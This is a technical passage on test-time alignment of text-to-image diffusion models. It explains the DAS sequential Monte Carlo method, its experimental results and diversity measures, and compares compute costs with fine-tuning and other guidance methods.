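You can also skip the fine-tuning and keep the base model's weights. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, introduced DAS (diffusion alignment as sampling), which tries to draw images directly from the reward-weighted distribution. It uses sequential Monte Carlo, a technique that develops several candidates in parallel and copies the promising ones:

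1. Start several candidates from different noise.
2. At each step, predict each candidate's finished image, and shift the denoising step in the direction that raises the predicted reward $\hat r$.
3. Give each candidate a weight.
4. When the weights become too uneven, draw a new set of candidates in proportion to them.

The weight is

$$w=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\tau_{t-1}\,\hat r(x_{t-1})-\tau_t\,\hat r(x_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

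where $m$ is the distribution of the shifted step. The exponential favours candidates whose predicted reward has risen, and the fraction lowers the weight of those that the base model would have been unlikely to produce. If four candidates have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, the new set contains on average two copies of the first, one of the second and half a copy of each of the others.

The factor $\tau_t$ rises from 0 to 1, so the reward has little influence at first, when predictions of the finished image are poor. With the recommended schedule, $\tau_t$ is about 0.41 halfway through if it reaches 1 at the last step. Kim, Kim and Park prove that estimates from DAS approach those of the reward-weighted distribution as the number of candidates grows. Their proof that the gradual schedule improves efficiency is weaker, because they show only that the schedule lowers an upper bound on the error.

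Experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared DAS with DDPO, AlignProp and several guidance methods, using the aesthetic score or PickScore as the reward. The diversity measures were the average LPIPS distance and truncated CLIP entropy, which measures how widely the images' CLIP embeddings spread along their main directions. DAS reached rewards similar to or higher than those of the fine-tuned models. Its diversity and its held-out HPSv2 and ImageReward scores stayed close to those of the guidance methods, which gained less reward.

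These results are promising, but neither diversity measure is ideal here. LPIPS rises with random texture, and both rewards are built on CLIP. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) warns that methods working directly on pixels or compressed images tend to satisfy the reward with meaningless noise, which could also raise LPIPS. The held-out scores make this less likely for DAS, although both scores could share errors with the rewards. Using DreamSim to compare images from the same prompt would be more convincing.

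Copying candidates can also reduce variety. Copies made late in the process share a layout, so the images from one run may include near-duplicates. Keeping only one image from each of several runs avoids this but discards most of the computation.

### Costs, and when to retrain instead

| Method | Extra memory | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | The base model's weights | About double |
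| Combined generation, ImageReFL | The base model's weights | Little or none |
| CADS | Almost none | Almost none |
| Feature self-guidance | Little | 7% on FLUX.1-dev |
| DAS | The reward model, several candidates and their gradients | Several times as long |

Most of these entries follow from how the methods work, and the 7% comes from Bhat and colleagues' timings. AIG and combined generation need almost no extra memory if the fine-tuned model uses LoRA. Classifier-free guidance also adds time because it takes two network passes per step. Sorokin and colleagues use it for the base model but not for the fine-tuned model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, combined generation that uses the base model for ten of its 40 steps therefore takes 50 passes per image, compared with 40 for ReFL alone and 80 for the base model alone.

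DAS takes much longer because it runs the network for every candidate and backpropagates through it to get the reward's gradient. Methods of this kind can need many candidates and still give unreliable estimates, according to *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Optimising the starting noise of each image can take even longer. Jena and colleagues estimate that one such method, DOODL, would need about 775 GPU hours for roughly 1,600 prompts, compared with less than half an hour for AIG.

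For a model that is already fine-tuned, combined generation is the best method to try first. You can test several switch points in an afternoon and plot the results as a reward–diversity curve, whereas each new KL setting in Jena and colleagues' experiments took 32 GPU hours of training. Combined generation suits rewards for style, and it lets users choose between variety and polish for each request.

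DAS makes more sense than fine-tuning when the reward changes often or you need few images. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out that fine-tuning has to be repeated for every model, reward and version. But if DAS adds 30 seconds of GPU time per image, 32 GPU hours of fine-tuning uses less compute once you generate more than 3,840 images. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) combines the two approaches by searching for varied, high-reward images and then training the model on them, so that later images need no search.

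Retraining is better when the reward depends on what is in the image, such as the number of objects, because the base model would get this wrong in the early steps. It is also better when the late steps can't reach the reward you need from the base model's layouts. In that case, training the late steps on such layouts, as ImageReFL and RefMix do, is more promising than switching models earlier, because an earlier switch lets the collapsed model determine the layout again.
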